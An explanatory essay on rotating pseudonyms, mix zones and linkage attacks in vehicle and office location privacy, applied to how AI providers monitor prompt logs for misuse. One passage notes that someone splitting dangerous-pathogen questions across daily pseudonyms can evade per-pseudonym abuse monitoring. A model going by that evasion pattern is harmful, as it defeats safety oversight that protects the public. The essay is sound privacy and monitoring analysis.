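# Rotating pseudonyms, sparse-region linkage and the monitoring of AI systems for abuse

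## Rotating pseudonyms and the monitoring of AI use

A pseudonym is an identifier that stands in for a person, an account or a device without naming it. Pseudonym rotation means replacing it with a new one, on a schedule or at chosen moments, so that nobody can follow one user for long. Researchers in location privacy have spent about two decades testing whether rotation hides people and vehicles that keep reporting their location. The same question arises for companies that run AI models and keep records of users' prompts to catch misuse. A small AI service with 200 users a day might give each user a new pseudonym every morning. One user has a rare disease. On Tuesday she asks how doctors treat it, on Wednesday what a certain drug for it does to the liver, and on Thursday whether her brother should get tested. The records hold her prompts under three different pseudonyms, without her name.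 Who can still tell that one person wrote all three?

As an invented example, suppose that each day one user in 10,000 has a reason to ask about this disease, and that the woman who asked on Tuesday has an even chance of returning to the subject on Wednesday. On Wednesday, the other 199 users will together write an average of about 0.02 prompts about it, and she will write an average of 0.5. The probability that a Wednesday prompt about the disease is hers is therefore roughly 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.02), or 96 percent. On a service with a million users, the others would write about 100 such prompts that day, and the probability would be about 0.5 percent. The rotation period, meaning the time one pseudonym stays in use, is a day in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the number of users.

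### Linkage, re-identification and the anonymity set

Privacy researchers call that crowd the anonymity set, meaning everyone who, as far as the observer knows, could be behind a record. In *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010) define anonymity from a particular attacker's point of view, so the same user can have a large anonymity set against one observer and a tiny one against another. They also point out that the set's size alone is a poor guide to how anonymous someone is. If one member is a much more likely candidate than the rest, adding more unlikely people does not protect her. Since observers seldom forget what they have learned, the set can shrink over time but does not normally grow back.

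Linkage is the inference that two pseudonyms, or two records, belong to the same person. Pfitzmann and Hansen call two messages unlinkable if the observer's probability that one person sent both is close to one divided by the number of senders. For the small service, that would be one in 200, or half a percent. For anyone who reads the two prompts about the disease, the probability is 96 percent.

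Re-identification connects a pseudonym to a named person. An observer who has linked the patient's three days of prompts still does not know who she is, but he now has a drug, a worry about the liver and a brother as clues, and no single day's prompt gave him all three. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), a guide for engineers who design internet standards, describes how a website that never asks its visitors to log in can identify them by matching its logs against those of a site that does.

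Rotating pseudonyms directly limits linkage, and it limits re-identification only as a result. Cooper and colleagues recommend rotation for this purpose because new or randomised identifiers make it harder to trace several communications back to one individual. They illustrate the danger of reusing an identifier with an example from Transport Layer Security, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. To resume an earlier connection, a browser could send that connection's session number unencrypted, which let anyone observing the traffic link the two connections without decrypting either.

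### Linking by identifiers and linking by content

That session number is an example of linkage through the identifiers themselves, which Khodaei and Papadimitratos (2020) call syntactic linking in *Cooperative Location Privacy in Vehicular Networks*. They study cars that broadcast their position and speed by radio for safety and sign the broadcasts with rotating pseudonyms. If only one car in an area changes its pseudonym, an eavesdropper can easily link the old one to the new. A driver's habit of changing pseudonyms at particular times can also link their pseudonyms. To prevent such linking, all the cars can change pseudonyms at the same moment, along with every other identifier, such as the network address. An AI service could do much the same by rotating all its users' pseudonyms at midnight, provided that no cookie or network address carries over into the next day.

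Semantic linking uses the content of messages to connect pseudonyms. A car broadcasts its location, speed and acceleration, along with its length and width to the nearest ten centimetres. Khodaei and Papadimitratos describe such details as "locally rare" when only a few vehicles nearby share them. If there is only one very long truck on the road, its new pseudonym is easy to link to its old one. For an AI service, the equivalent is a prompt whose topic, wording or details few other users share, and changing the user's pseudonym at midnight does not alter the prompt.

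The standard vocabulary is of little help here, because Pfitzmann and Hansen assume in most of their definitions that the attacker learns nothing about the sender from a message's content. That is reasonable when the attacker is tapping an encrypted line. But they concede that a message cannot be hidden from its recipient, and the recipient of a prompt is the company running the model. Their definitions can still be applied to AI records, but a privacy guarantee that depends on this assumption does not hold for them.

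Prompts vary in how much their content reveals about who wrote them. Ken Liu, who created the Open Anonymity Project with Erik Chi to let people use AI models without revealing who they are, gives two examples in *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*, an episode of the podcast The Brave Technologist. Many people would ask where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto, so the question is sensitive only when a name is attached. But someone who pastes in a CV and then starts an hour of therapy has identified himself, whatever the service strips from the request. The patient with the rare disease falls in between, because no single prompt of hers contains her name, but very few people could have written the whole series.

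Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, measured this on real conversations. They used SWE-Chat, a collection of exchanges between programmers and AI coding agents, and WildChat, a much larger set of general chats with OpenAI's models. They treated the most recent 25% of each dataset as anonymous and the earlier 75% as history that a provider could already link to its users. They then converted each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

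They ran two tests, one of linkage and one of re-identification. In the linkage test, the software sorted the anonymous conversations into groups by author. It scored between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means that every group holds all of one author's conversations and no others. Simple baselines such as random grouping scored 0.1 to 0.3. In the re-identification test, the software matched anonymous conversations to known users. It correctly identified 50 to 75 percent of the SWE-Chat users who had a history, and about 10 percent of such WildChat users. It wrongly matched no more than a tenth of the users without a history to a known user.

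The SWE-Chat figure should be read with caution because it comes from only about 30 people and counts a user as found if a single one of his conversations was traced to him. In WildChat, which is more like a public chatbot, roughly nine in ten known users were not identified, but the method used embeddings and fairly simple matching, and stronger tools exist. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that language models, even publicly available ones, outperform classical methods at unmasking pseudonymous online accounts, and that the risk grows with every small detail a person posts. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) examines whether an AI agent can combine anonymised traces to guess who a specific person is. It calls this "inference-driven linkage", although by the definitions above it is re-identification. Language models have not yet shown the same advantage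 on prompts. When Pham and colleagues used them to re-rank candidate matches, the early results were no better than before and cost more. Prompts are often only a line or two of instruction, which may be part of the reason.

### Four observers

Whether the patient has any protection depends on who the observer is. Cooper and colleagues use "observer" only for parties with at least tacit permission to handle the data, and call an intruder on the line an "eavesdropper". Here, "observer" means anyone who attempts linkage, with or without permission. Four observers matter.

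An eavesdropper on the network sees which address contacts the service, when, how often, and how much encrypted data goes each way. Inferring things from such patterns is called traffic analysis, and on a service with few users, a person who connects every night at eleven is not hard to follow. Encryption keeps the eavesdropper from reading about the disease. If the service's daily pseudonym also travels inside the encryption, he can't see it, so rotating it makes no difference to him.

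An analyst inside the provider works with its monitoring records, which are the prompts, responses, classifier scores, identifiers and timing data that the provider keeps or processes to detect misuse. If the analyst can read prompts labelled with daily pseudonyms, mentions of the rare disease let the analyst link the same user's pseudonyms across days. This may not be possible if the analyst sees only alerts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews an alert-only system for business customers whose prompts the company has agreed not to retain. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI's staff receive the category and severity of an alert without the text behind it.

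A provider that issues the daily pseudonyms itself can keep a table of which account received which. Rotation then gives the patient no protection from the provider as a whole, as distinct from any one of its employees. Chi makes a related complaint about ChatGPT's incognito mode, which he says removes a chat from the visible history but leaves it tied to the user's account. Car networks deliberately keep such a table, or the means to rebuild it, so that the authorities that issue pseudonyms can recover a vehicle's long-term identity when it misbehaves. The pseudonyms therefore protect drivers from strangers with radio receivers but not from those authorities acting together. Users who want protection from an AI provider need a third party to separate their prompts from their identities. Pham and colleagues assume a trusted proxy that removes names, addresses and timing before forwarding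 prompts, so the provider in their experiments has to rely on content.

The last observer is an outsider who obtains the records later, through a leak or a court. Pham and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying of sensitive chats that, in the event of a lawsuit, "we could be required to produce that." How well rotation protects users from this observer depends on what the provider still has on file. The outsider must work from the prompts if the provider has deleted the table of accounts, but if the table comes with the prompts, the daily pseudonyms give no protection. An outsider may also know things the provider doesn't. A former employer who knows of the diagnosis, and knows that the patient used this service, may need only one prompt to identify the patient.

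### From roads to prompts

*Mix Zones*, by Beresford and Stajano, refines a method for protecting location privacy. The method is built around the mix zone, an area in which nobody can observe the users and each of them changes pseudonym, so that an observer outside has trouble matching those who leave with those who entered. The paper assumes a hostile observer who pools everything visible to the location-based applications. The same setup can be applied to AI records, with the parts corresponding as follows.

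| Location privacy | Monitoring of AI use |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | User |
| Position report | Prompt |
| Mix zone | Gap between two sessions, during which the pseudonym changes |
| Traffic density | Number of similar users active in the same period |
| Eavesdropper | Reader of the records |

This model still needs to be tested, and it could fail in places. Movement is fairly predictable over short distances. Beresford and Stajano observe that two people walking down a corridor in opposite directions will probably both keep going, and an attacker can use this to pair the pseudonyms at either end. Prompts are not predictable in this way. The patient may well ask about her liver at noon and about soup at six, and nothing in the first prompt points to the second. On the other hand, a car's speed and heading are out of date within seconds, whereas a chronic illness can appear in someone's prompts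 for years.

The gap between sessions also hides users less well than a mix zone does. A mix zone hides people only if several of them pass through at about the same time. A user who stops for the night mixes with nobody unless other people with similar interests also stop and start again under new pseudonyms. The table therefore counts similar users rather than all users. A service with a million customers has many who want help with a cover letter, but someone whose disease has forty known cases may be the only user asking about it.

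Beresford and Stajano place a trusted intermediary between the users and the applications to handle the pseudonyms. An AI provider often both issues the pseudonyms and reads what people write under them. The model fits better where a separate proxy issues the pseudonyms, or where the observer is an analyst or an outsider who never sees the table of accounts.

A provider also has a reason to link requests that a stranger with a radio receiver lacks, because some misuse can be detected only when requests are linked. Linking them also exposes the people who made them. OpenAI writes that harmful intentions often become clear only from several interactions viewed together, as when someone repeatedly probes the safeguards or passes off a threat as routine research. A person who spreads thirty questions about growing a dangerous pathogen over thirty daily pseudonyms leaves much the same trail as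 the patient with her rare disease, and software that examines each pseudonym separately will find one ordinary-looking question under each.

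## How a mix zone separates an old pseudonym from a new one

Beresford and Stajano (2003), in *Location Privacy in Pervasive Computing*, introduced the mix zone after a simpler defence had failed on data from a real office. Almost every researcher at AT&T Labs Cambridge wore a "bat", a small transmitter that ceiling sensors could usually locate to within three centimetres. The simpler defence was to give each person a permanent pseudonym as the only identifier that location-based applications received. Beresford and Stajano identified every user by finding the desk where each pseudonym was located most of the time, then checking who spent more time at that desk than anyone else.

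Frequent changes of pseudonym break up the long record needed to answer those questions. But each change has to happen out of sight, because otherwise the new pseudonym appears within centimetres of where the old one disappeared, and any observer can link the two.

In the mix zone design, trusted software sits between the sensors and the applications. Each application covers an area, such as the pavement in front of a coffee shop, and receives a subscriber's position only while she is inside it. The mix zone is the space between these areas, where no application receives anything about these subscribers. Suppose a woman leaves the coffee shop under pseudonym A. As she enters the mix zone, the software stops reporting her position and gives her a new pseudonym, B, that nobody has used before. Some time later, B appears at the bank. An observer who pools all the applications' records knows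 when and where A entered the zone and B left it, and knows the same about everyone else who crossed, but can't see what happened inside.

Mix zones adapt a design first made for email. In *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms*, Chaum (1981) proposed a computer called a mix, which collects a batch of equally long encrypted messages and removes a layer of encryption from each, so that none looks the way it did on arrival. It then sends them on in alphabetical order, which hides their order of arrival. The mix also deletes duplicates, because a message that went in twice and came out twice would be easy to recognise.

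Mixing people is harder to control than mixing messages. A mix can hold messages until it has enough of them, but nobody can keep people in a corridor until enough others arrive, and they leave by the door they were already heading for. The software could refuse to report a user's position again until enough others had shared the zone with her. Beresford and Stajano mention 20 people as a possible threshold but note that applications would stop responding in the meantime.

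### Matching entries to exits

If ten people enter a mix zone and ten leave it, there are 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways to pair the old pseudonyms with the new ones. An observer can discard many pairings that would require impossible movements, such as leaving before arriving or walking through a wall, and weight the rest by how people usually move. In their follow-up paper, Beresford and Stajano describe this as a graph with the old pseudonyms on one side and the new ones on the other. Each line between an old and a new pseudonym gives the probability that they belong to the same person. These probabilities come from a movement matrix, a table of how often people who entered at one point left at another. Standard algorithms then quickly find the best complete pairing, which matches each old pseudonym with exactly one new one.

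The observer also needs to know how likely that pairing is to be correct. Suppose the best pairing has a probability of 1 in 100 and the only two alternatives have 1 in 150 each. One of the three must have happened, so the best one is 43 percent likely. A large crowd has too many possible pairings to check them all. The method in the follow-up paper lists them one at a time, and its estimate of the users' anonymity can only rise as it finds more.

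The movement matrix for the first-floor hallway of the Cambridge office, with a position reading every five seconds, contains 176 crossings from east to west and 125 from west to east. It also contains 24 cases in which someone entered from the east and went back out the same way, and one such case on the west side. If two people enter at the same time, one from each end, and two new pseudonyms come out, one at each end, then either both people walked straight through or both turned round.

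The weight of each explanation is the product of its two counts. It is 176 × 125 = 22,000 if both people walked straight through and 24 × 1 = 24 if both turned round. The probability of two U-turns is 24 / 22,024, or about 0.1 percent, so the observer can link both pairs of pseudonyms with 99.9 percent confidence.

### Entropy

If we only count candidates, each of these two people has an anonymity set of two. Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 as a measure of information, also accounts for how likely each candidate is. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability the observer assigns to each candidate and H is in bits. For n equally likely candidates, H is log₂ n, so two candidates give 1 bit and 20 give about 4.3. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally likely candidates that would leave the observer just as unsure.

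Suppose an attacker thinks that a new pseudonym belongs to one of two users with probability 0.9 and to the other with 0.1. The entropy is H = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits, which is equivalent to 2^0.47, or about 1.4, equally likely users. The second user therefore adds less than half the cover that a head count suggests.

| Case | Candidates | Entropy (bits) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
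| Two users, equally likely | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Two users, 0.9 and 0.1 | 2 | 0.47 | 1.4 |
| Two people crossing the hallway | 2 | 0.012 | 1.01 |
| Patient on the AI service with 200 users | 200 | 0.53 | 1.4 |

In the last row, the patient with the rare disease has a probability of 96 percent. The other 199 users share the remaining 4 percent, so together they hide her little better than a single unlikely alternative would.

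A person's entropy can change after she has left the zone, because it depends partly on where other people exit. Beresford and Stajano imagine two people who enter a square zone together, one from the north and one from the east. One of them leaves to the south. If the other then leaves to the south as well, the two possible pairings are equally likely and each person has 1 bit of anonymity. If the other leaves to the west, it is more likely that both walked straight across. The paper gives 0.47 bits for this case, but the frequencies it prints imply odds of 9 to 4, and so 0.89 bits.

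### Tests on an office

For their main test, Beresford and Stajano took two weeks of working-hours data from the bats, more than 3.4 million sightings, and marked three hypothetical mix zones on the floor plan. They then lengthened the interval between position readings to simulate slower location systems, since more people pass through a zone in a longer interval.

In the smallest zone, the first-floor hallway, readings had to be at least eight minutes apart for the average anonymity set to reach two. That is too long for an application that moves a user's desktop to the nearest screen. Adding the main corridor to the zone made no significant difference. A zone covering the stairwell and the hallways and corridors of all three floors reached two with readings every 15 seconds, which is much better, but an anonymity set of two is still very small.

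Even those figures overstate the privacy of the large zone. At the top walking speed in the data, 1.2 metres per second, a person would need about 50 seconds to walk its length, so people 15 seconds apart have not really mixed. More than half of all movements covered less than ten metres. Someone could share the zone with 20 others and still be the only person on the second floor, where an observer would see one pseudonym at a time and guess that they all belonged to the same person. Beresford and Stajano concluded that their technique could not give adequate privacy in this building. They expected it to do better for mobile phones in a city centre, but had no data to test this.

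In his dissertation, *Location privacy in ubiquitous computing*, Beresford (2005) carried out the full matching attack on the first floor. He placed application zones around computers, a few wall buttons and a doorway, and treated the remaining space as the mix zone. He built the movement matrix from January 2002 data and tested it on a week in February. He matched each new pseudonym to the most likely old one and correctly followed more than 83 percent of the movements across the zone. He could often follow the same person through several pseudonym changes in a row.

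Some of these successes were easy because many visits to the mix zone lasted less than two seconds. These short visits were partly due to sensor errors and partly due to researchers at the edge of a computer zone repeatedly turning between the keyboard and the desk. When a pseudonym disappears beside a computer and another appears there a second later, the two are easy to link. The attack's matrix also drew on what people did inside the zone the month before, which an outsider might not know. But Beresford argues that a designer has to overestimate the attacker, because nobody can know exactly what an attacker has learned. He attributed the poor result to a small group of people who mostly stayed at their desks.

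### Why roads make matching easier

In *Attack-resilient Mix-zones over Road Networks*, Palanisamy and Liu give three conditions for a perfect mix zone. At least k users must be inside before any of them leaves. Each user must stay for a random length of time, and each must be equally likely to leave by any exit, regardless of where they entered. Road junctions don't meet the last two conditions, because drivers have only a few roads to choose from and cross at roughly the usual speed for the road.

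If every car took exactly the same time to cross the zone, cars would leave in the order they entered, and an observer could use that order to match the cars entering with the cars leaving. Traffic in a single lane comes close to this. Sampigethaya, Li and colleagues point out in *AMOEBA* that drivers adjust their speed to keep a safe distance from the car in front.

A timing attack exploits this regularity. The observer notes when each car entered, and when a new pseudonym appears, he works out how likely each car was to emerge at that moment. In an example from Palanisamy and Liu, three cars have likelihoods of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.05. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 42, 38 and 21 percent. A transition attack uses turns instead of times. The observer knows from earlier traffic how many of the cars leaving by a given road came from each of the other roads, and since few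 drivers make U-turns, he can usually ignore any car that would have had to make one. He can also combine the two attacks.

The shape of the zone matters too. Suppose a square mix zone half a mile across is centred on a junction where a highway with an average speed of 60 miles per hour crosses a residential street with an average of 20. If two cars enter together, one on each road, and drive straight on, the highway car comes out after about 30 seconds and the other after about 90. An observer can use that difference to match each car's old pseudonym to its new one.

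One remedy is to shift the zone's edges so that drivers on every road need the same time to reach the centre at average speed. This fails when someone drives unusually slowly. A driver who goes 10 miles per hour on the residential stretch comes out after almost two and a half minutes, and a driver who had used only the highway would have had to go about 6 miles per hour to take that long.

Palanisamy and Liu's system, MobiMix, starts the mix zone at the centre of the junction and extends it only along the roads leading out. Every car that leaves by a given road therefore covers the same stretch inside the zone, with the same range of speeds, so its travel time no longer depends on the road it came from. To resist first-in-first-out matching, MobiMix counts only cars that entered within a short time of one another, and it makes the zone long enough for differences in speed to outweigh differences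 in arrival time. To resist transition attacks, it counts only cars from roads whose drivers are about equally likely to have taken that exit.

Palanisamy and Liu judge the result by pairwise entropy rather than ordinary entropy. Pairwise entropy takes two cars at a time as though they were the only candidates, and a good zone should give close to 1 bit for every pair. Ordinary entropy can be high even when one candidate is far too likely, because many unlikely candidates can raise it. For example, an observer might give one car a 50 percent chance and spread the other 50 percent evenly over 1,000 cars. The entropy is then about 6 bits, the same as for 63 equally likely cars, yet the observer's first guess is right half the time.

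Palanisamy and Liu tested the designs in a simulation of 10,000 cars on a map of north-west Atlanta. After a timing attack, the MobiMix zones had an average pairwise entropy close to 1 bit. The shifted rectangles had about 0.8 bits, and ordinary rectangles did badly. But the simulated drivers took the shortest route between random points, whereas real drivers tend to go to work the same way every morning. Palanisamy and Liu leave the problem of observers who know such habits to later research.

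Drivers also lose location-based services while inside a zone, because MobiMix sends no position to applications from there, and the zone has to be longer at quiet junctions. The number of zones a driver passes through depends on where the zones are placed. With 478 zones at randomly chosen junctions, more than 60 percent of drivers went through fewer than ten in ten minutes. When the placement algorithm took account of traffic and spread the zones evenly over the map, almost everyone went through at least ten.

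### Silent periods and encrypted mix zones

A driver can do without restaurant tips for half a minute, but interrupting safety messages is risky because other cars use them to avoid collisions. The simplest mix zone for cars that send these messages is a silent period, when a car stops transmitting for a random length of time and resumes under a new pseudonym. If a neighbouring car also changes its pseudonym during the silence, the observer may track the wrong car afterwards.

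How long a car can stay silent depends on what its messages are for. Sampigethaya and colleagues consider cars that drive close together at a set speed, which have to broadcast at least every 100 to 500 milliseconds. At 30 metres per second, a car covers only 3 to 15 metres in that time, so an observer knows where to look for it. A longer silence hides the car better but leaves the drivers around it without warnings. Sampigethaya and colleagues suggest that cars go silent while changing lanes or joining or leaving a motorway, because their movements are less predictable then and, according to the accident research they cite, crashes are less common than in steady lane driving.

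Silence does less harm when the messages are used only for traffic statistics. Blum and Okosun (2012), in *Maximizing Mix Zone Effectiveness for the Mitigation of De-anonymization Threats*, discuss a draft standard for collecting such data. Each time a car delivers its data to a roadside base station, it changes its identifier and stops collecting data for a random period. Based on their simulations, they suggest placing the base stations so that cars change identifiers just before the middle of a motorway interchange. For users of an AI service, the gap between two sessions is a silent period, and they lose nothing by it.

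An encrypted mix zone lets cars keep sending safety messages. In *Mix-Zones for Location Privacy in Vehicular Networks*, Freudiger, Raya and colleagues propose a version in which a radio unit at a junction gives every legitimate car a shared secret key as it arrives. Inside the zone, cars encrypt their messages with this key and change pseudonyms. Cars approaching the junction can get the key from those already inside, so they can read the warnings too. An eavesdropper without the key receives only scrambled messages until the cars leave.

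This requires equipment at every junction and a way of distributing keys that doesn't leak anything. In *Formal Analysis of Privacy for Vehicular Mix-Zones*, Dahl, Delaune and Steel (2010) checked the key protocol with a program for analysing security protocols, found attacks on privacy and proposed a fix. Encryption also doesn't stop an eavesdropper from seeing where and when cars enter and leave. Freudiger and colleagues distinguish a weak observer, who knows only which cars were in the zone, from a strong one, who also knows their times and routes. N cars give the full log₂ N bits against the weak observer, but fewer against the strong one, who can use timing and transition attacks. Khodaei and Papadimitratos likewise find that the protection depends heavily on the shape of the zone, how vehicles move and how many there are.

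The shared key does not protect against insiders. Anyone who bought enough cars and stationed them at the right junctions would receive the keys legitimately, and Freudiger and colleagues leave defending against this observer to future work. An AI provider that reads its own users' prompts is in a similar position to the owner of those cars.

Papadimitratos (2021), in *Mix-Zones in Wireless Mobile Networks*, wrote that mix zones had not left "the research realm", though preparatory studies for European car standards had considered them.

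### How long an observer can follow someone

Entropy measures how unsure an observer is at one pseudonym change. Someone who wants to know where a driver went all day has to get many changes right, so researchers also measure tracking success, the share of pseudonym changes, or of users, that an observer follows correctly. Beresford's 83 percent is a tracking success rate per change. If every change were equally hard and independent of the others, an observer with that rate would follow a person through five changes in a row about 39 percent of the time.

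Success rates can be compared only when the tasks are similar. *Connected Vehicles* reports a real-world experiment on a campus that tracked a security guard's vehicle with 78 percent success, using just two radio receivers. The task was to tell whether the vehicle was in the residential or the business part of the campus. If it had spent equal time in both, a random guess would have been right half the time. Beresford's observer, by contrast, had to pick out one pseudonym among all those that had entered the zone.

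Time to confusion measures how long an observer can follow a target before he is no longer sure that he has the right one. The threshold for being unsure is usually a level of entropy. With two candidates and a threshold of 0.47 bits, for instance, the observer counts as confused once the probability of the likelier candidate falls below 90 percent. The same entropy can correspond to a few minutes of tracking where people change pseudonyms often, or several days where they keep each one for a day.

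Entropy and time to confusion measure how uncertain the observer is, but not whether he is wrong. An observer who assigns a probability of 90 percent to the wrong person and 10 percent to the right one has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, even though his best guess is wrong. *Quantifying Location Privacy*, by Shokri, Theodorakopoulos and colleagues, favors measuring the observer's expected error instead. This is the average distance between the routes he considers possible and the route the person really took, weighted by the probability he gives each route. In the study, the distance between two routes is the share of moments at which they put the person in different places. The study keeps each user's pseudonym fixed, but the measure would also work for changing pseudonyms.

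## Why pseudonym changes fail where few people are present

A sparse region is a place or time with so few users that a pseudonym change leaves a small anonymity set. On a country road at three in the morning, for example, a driver may cross a mix zone without meeting another car. An observer who sees one pseudonym enter and one leave then knows that both belong to the same driver.

People can also be easy to follow when they change pseudonyms in a crowd. Suppose a nurse lives in a small village and works at a hospital 60 kilometres away. She changes her pseudonym once a day at a railway station, where hundreds of other people change theirs at the same moment, so nobody watching the station can tell which new pseudonym is hers. But each of her pseudonyms visits both the village and the hospital. If nobody else travels between the two, an observer can link all her pseudonyms without watching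 the station.

The driver has too few people around her when she changes her pseudonym, and changing it more often would not help if she is alone each time. The nurse's problem is that too few people share her overall pattern of movement, so a busier station would not help her.

### The chance of changing alone

The mathematical model in *On the Age of Pseudonyms in Mobile Ad Hoc Networks*, by Freudiger, Manshaei and colleagues, sets the observer's uncertainty to zero when someone changes pseudonyms alone.

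A simple calculation, not based on any real road, illustrates how often a driver is alone in a mix zone. Suppose cars arrive at random, at an average rate of r per minute, and each stays for t minutes. If t is one minute, a driver who arrives at noon overlaps with any car that arrived in the minute before noon, because it is still inside, and with any car that arrives in the minute after, because she is still inside. In general, she overlaps with the cars that arrive within a window of length 2t. The number of other cars arriving in that window follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 2rt, so the probability that there are none is e^(−2rt).

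| Arrivals per hour | Average number of companions | Chance of being alone | Chance of at most one companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.7 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 60 | 2 | 14% | 41% |
| 20 | 0.67 | 51% | 86% |
| 6 | 0.2 | 82% | 98% |

The table is based on a stay of one minute. With six arrivals an hour, a driver would have to stay for 23 minutes to bring her chance of being alone below 1 percent.

The formula overstates the driver's privacy. It counts a car that leaves one second after she arrives as a companion, although an observer could easily tell the two apart. It also assumes that every car changes its pseudonym. If only half do, the useful arrival rate is r/2, and the chance of changing alone at 60 arrivals an hour rises from 14 to 37 percent.

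An average can hide how little protection some people have. Suppose 114 cars an hour pass through the zone during the day and six an hour at night, each for 12 hours. Averaged over all drivers, the chance of being alone in the zone is only 6 percent, because most of them travel by day, but for night drivers it is still 82 percent.

### An eavesdropper in Luxembourg

Khodaei and Papadimitratos, at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, measured how well an eavesdropper could link pseudonyms across encrypted mix zones at different times of day. They simulated 24 hours of traffic in and around Luxembourg City, with about 138,000 vehicles making 288,000 trips on a realistic road network. They placed 25 mix zones at some of the busiest junctions, each with an eavesdropper beside it who could hear every car approaching and leaving but could not read the encrypted messages inside.

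The eavesdropper's software first sorts cars by the length they broadcast and sets aside those that kept their pseudonym. It then uses the shape of the zone and the speed limits to work out the shortest and longest plausible crossing times. It treats an old and a new pseudonym as a possible match if they pass four tests:

- The time between the last message under the old pseudonym and the first under the new one is plausible.
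- The two pseudonyms were never on the air at the same moment.
- A road leads from the place of the last message to the place of the first.
- The new pseudonym is moving away from one of the zone's exits.

Several new pseudonyms often pass all four tests. Khodaei and Papadimitratos then give the eavesdropper half a point if the right pseudonym is one of two candidates, a third of a point if it is one of three, and nothing if it is not among them. The score is therefore his expected success if he picks a candidate at random, and it is higher than the share of cars he can link with certainty.

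By this measure, the eavesdropper linked 68 percent of pseudonyms over the whole day, about 73 percent outside rush hour and about 62 percent during it. The rate was lower in rush hour, as expected, but he still linked most pseudonyms then. One reason is that cars don't stay in the zone long. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car crosses a zone with a radius of 100 metres in about 15 seconds. By the formula above, it would then take 240 arrivals an hour to bring a driver's chance of being alone down to 14 percent. Another reason is that a second car hides a driver only if it is the same length as hers and could plausibly have left the zone when and where she did.

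These results probably overstate how well the mix zones protect drivers, because drivers would have been easier to track at quieter junctions. But real eavesdroppers would miss some messages, and few could afford to watch 25 junctions.

### Several changes in a row

If all changes were independent and equally hard to follow, the eavesdropper would track a car through five in a row about 21 percent of the time outside rush hour (0.73^5) and about 9 percent of the time during it (0.62^5). Few trips in the KTH simulation were long enough for five changes. About 36 percent of vehicles changed pseudonym once, 38 percent twice and 20 percent three times.

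Independence is doubtful, because a car that is easy to link at one junction is often easy to link at the next for the same reason. An unusually long van is just as long at the next junction, and someone driving at three in the morning is likely to find every junction empty. Suppose that at each change the eavesdropper succeeds 96 percent of the time with half of all cars and 50 percent of the time with the other half. His average is still 73 percent, but he now follows 42 percent of cars through all five changes instead of 21 percent. For the same average, differences of this kind between cars always raise the share of complete trails, and the cars that are easiest to link account for nearly all of those trails.

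*How well can your car be tracked*, by Escher, Sontowski and colleagues, provides some evidence on this. It uses the same Luxembourg traffic model, without buses or through traffic, and the cars change pseudonyms on a schedule recommended by the European Union's platform for connected vehicles. Each car takes a new pseudonym when it sets off, another after 800 to 1,500 metres, and a third after at least 800 metres more and a further two to six minutes of driving. The eavesdropper has receivers at up to 200 junctions, and everything between them counts as a mix zone. He learns the usual routes and travel times from cars that keep the same pseudonym between two receivers, then looks for the best overall matching of old and new pseudonyms for the rest.

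The next table shows how often he linked a car's whole observed journey, by the number of times the car reappeared under a new pseudonym. The last column shows the rate expected if each link were an independent attempt with the first row's success rate.

| Links needed | Cars | Whole journey linked | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91,624 | 74% | 74% |
| 2 | 29,740 | 63% | 55% |
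| 3 | 311 | 63% | 40% |

The last group is small, and cars that needed more links may have differed in other ways too. Still, the share of complete journeys falls much more slowly than it would if the links were independent. Escher and colleagues also report that the eavesdropper linked more than 80 percent of all observed cars over their entire route, but about 41 percent of the cars needed no linking across a mix zone, so the figure overstates the eavesdropper's success with the rest.

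When the eavesdropper used only positions and times, 12 percent of the links he made were correct, since cars could take many routes between two receivers and traffic lights delayed them unpredictably. When he also used each car's length and width, 71 percent were correct. To make the sizes realistic, Escher and colleagues took them from Luxembourg's register of 322,359 passenger cars. In it, 99 cars had a combination of length and width that no other car shared, so even heavy traffic would not give them a match. Another 18,903 shared theirs with fewer than 100 others. The most common size covered 8,703 cars, and a driver of one of those has a fair chance of meeting a match on the road. The attack became less precise as traffic increased, because more cars of the same size were on the road together.

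### A real car on a campus

Both Luxembourg studies are simulations, but the field test in *Connected Vehicles* followed a real security vehicle around the University of Twente campus in the Netherlands for 16 days. The vehicle sent 2.7 million messages on 411 trips. The two receivers picked up only about 2.5 percent of them, but that was enough to place the vehicle in the right half of the campus 78 percent of the time and on the right road 40 percent of the time. Gaps in reception matter less than one might expect, because a vehicle seen turning into a road stays on it until the next junction.

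The researchers then used the vehicle's own log to calculate what more receivers would have achieved. Receivers at eight well-chosen junctions out of 21 would have identified the right road 90 percent of the time. At about €500 each, they would have cost about €4,000.

Only one vehicle in the experiment carried a transmitter, so a new pseudonym would not have hidden it, and the experiment did not test pseudonym changes. *Connected Vehicles* instead models their effect, assuming that three other cars on the same road change pseudonyms at the same time and that the observer cannot tell the four apart. Under those assumptions, if a vehicle changed its pseudonym every five minutes, an observer would need 12 receivers to track it as well as eight would without the changes. A patrol car on an empty campus at night would seldom have three such cars on the same road, so the observer would seldom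 need the extra receivers.

### Few people with the same pattern

Even in a large population, few people go to the same places at the same times. De Montjoye and his co-authors examined hourly records of each person's location, to the nearest mobile-phone antenna. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95 percent of the people in the data.

Making the records coarser does not help much. According to the same research, the uniqueness of people's traces falls roughly as the 1/10 power of the resolution. By that rule, making the data ten times coarser would reduce the share of unique people by about a fifth, from 95 to about 75 percent. Halving that share would require data about 1,000 times coarser.

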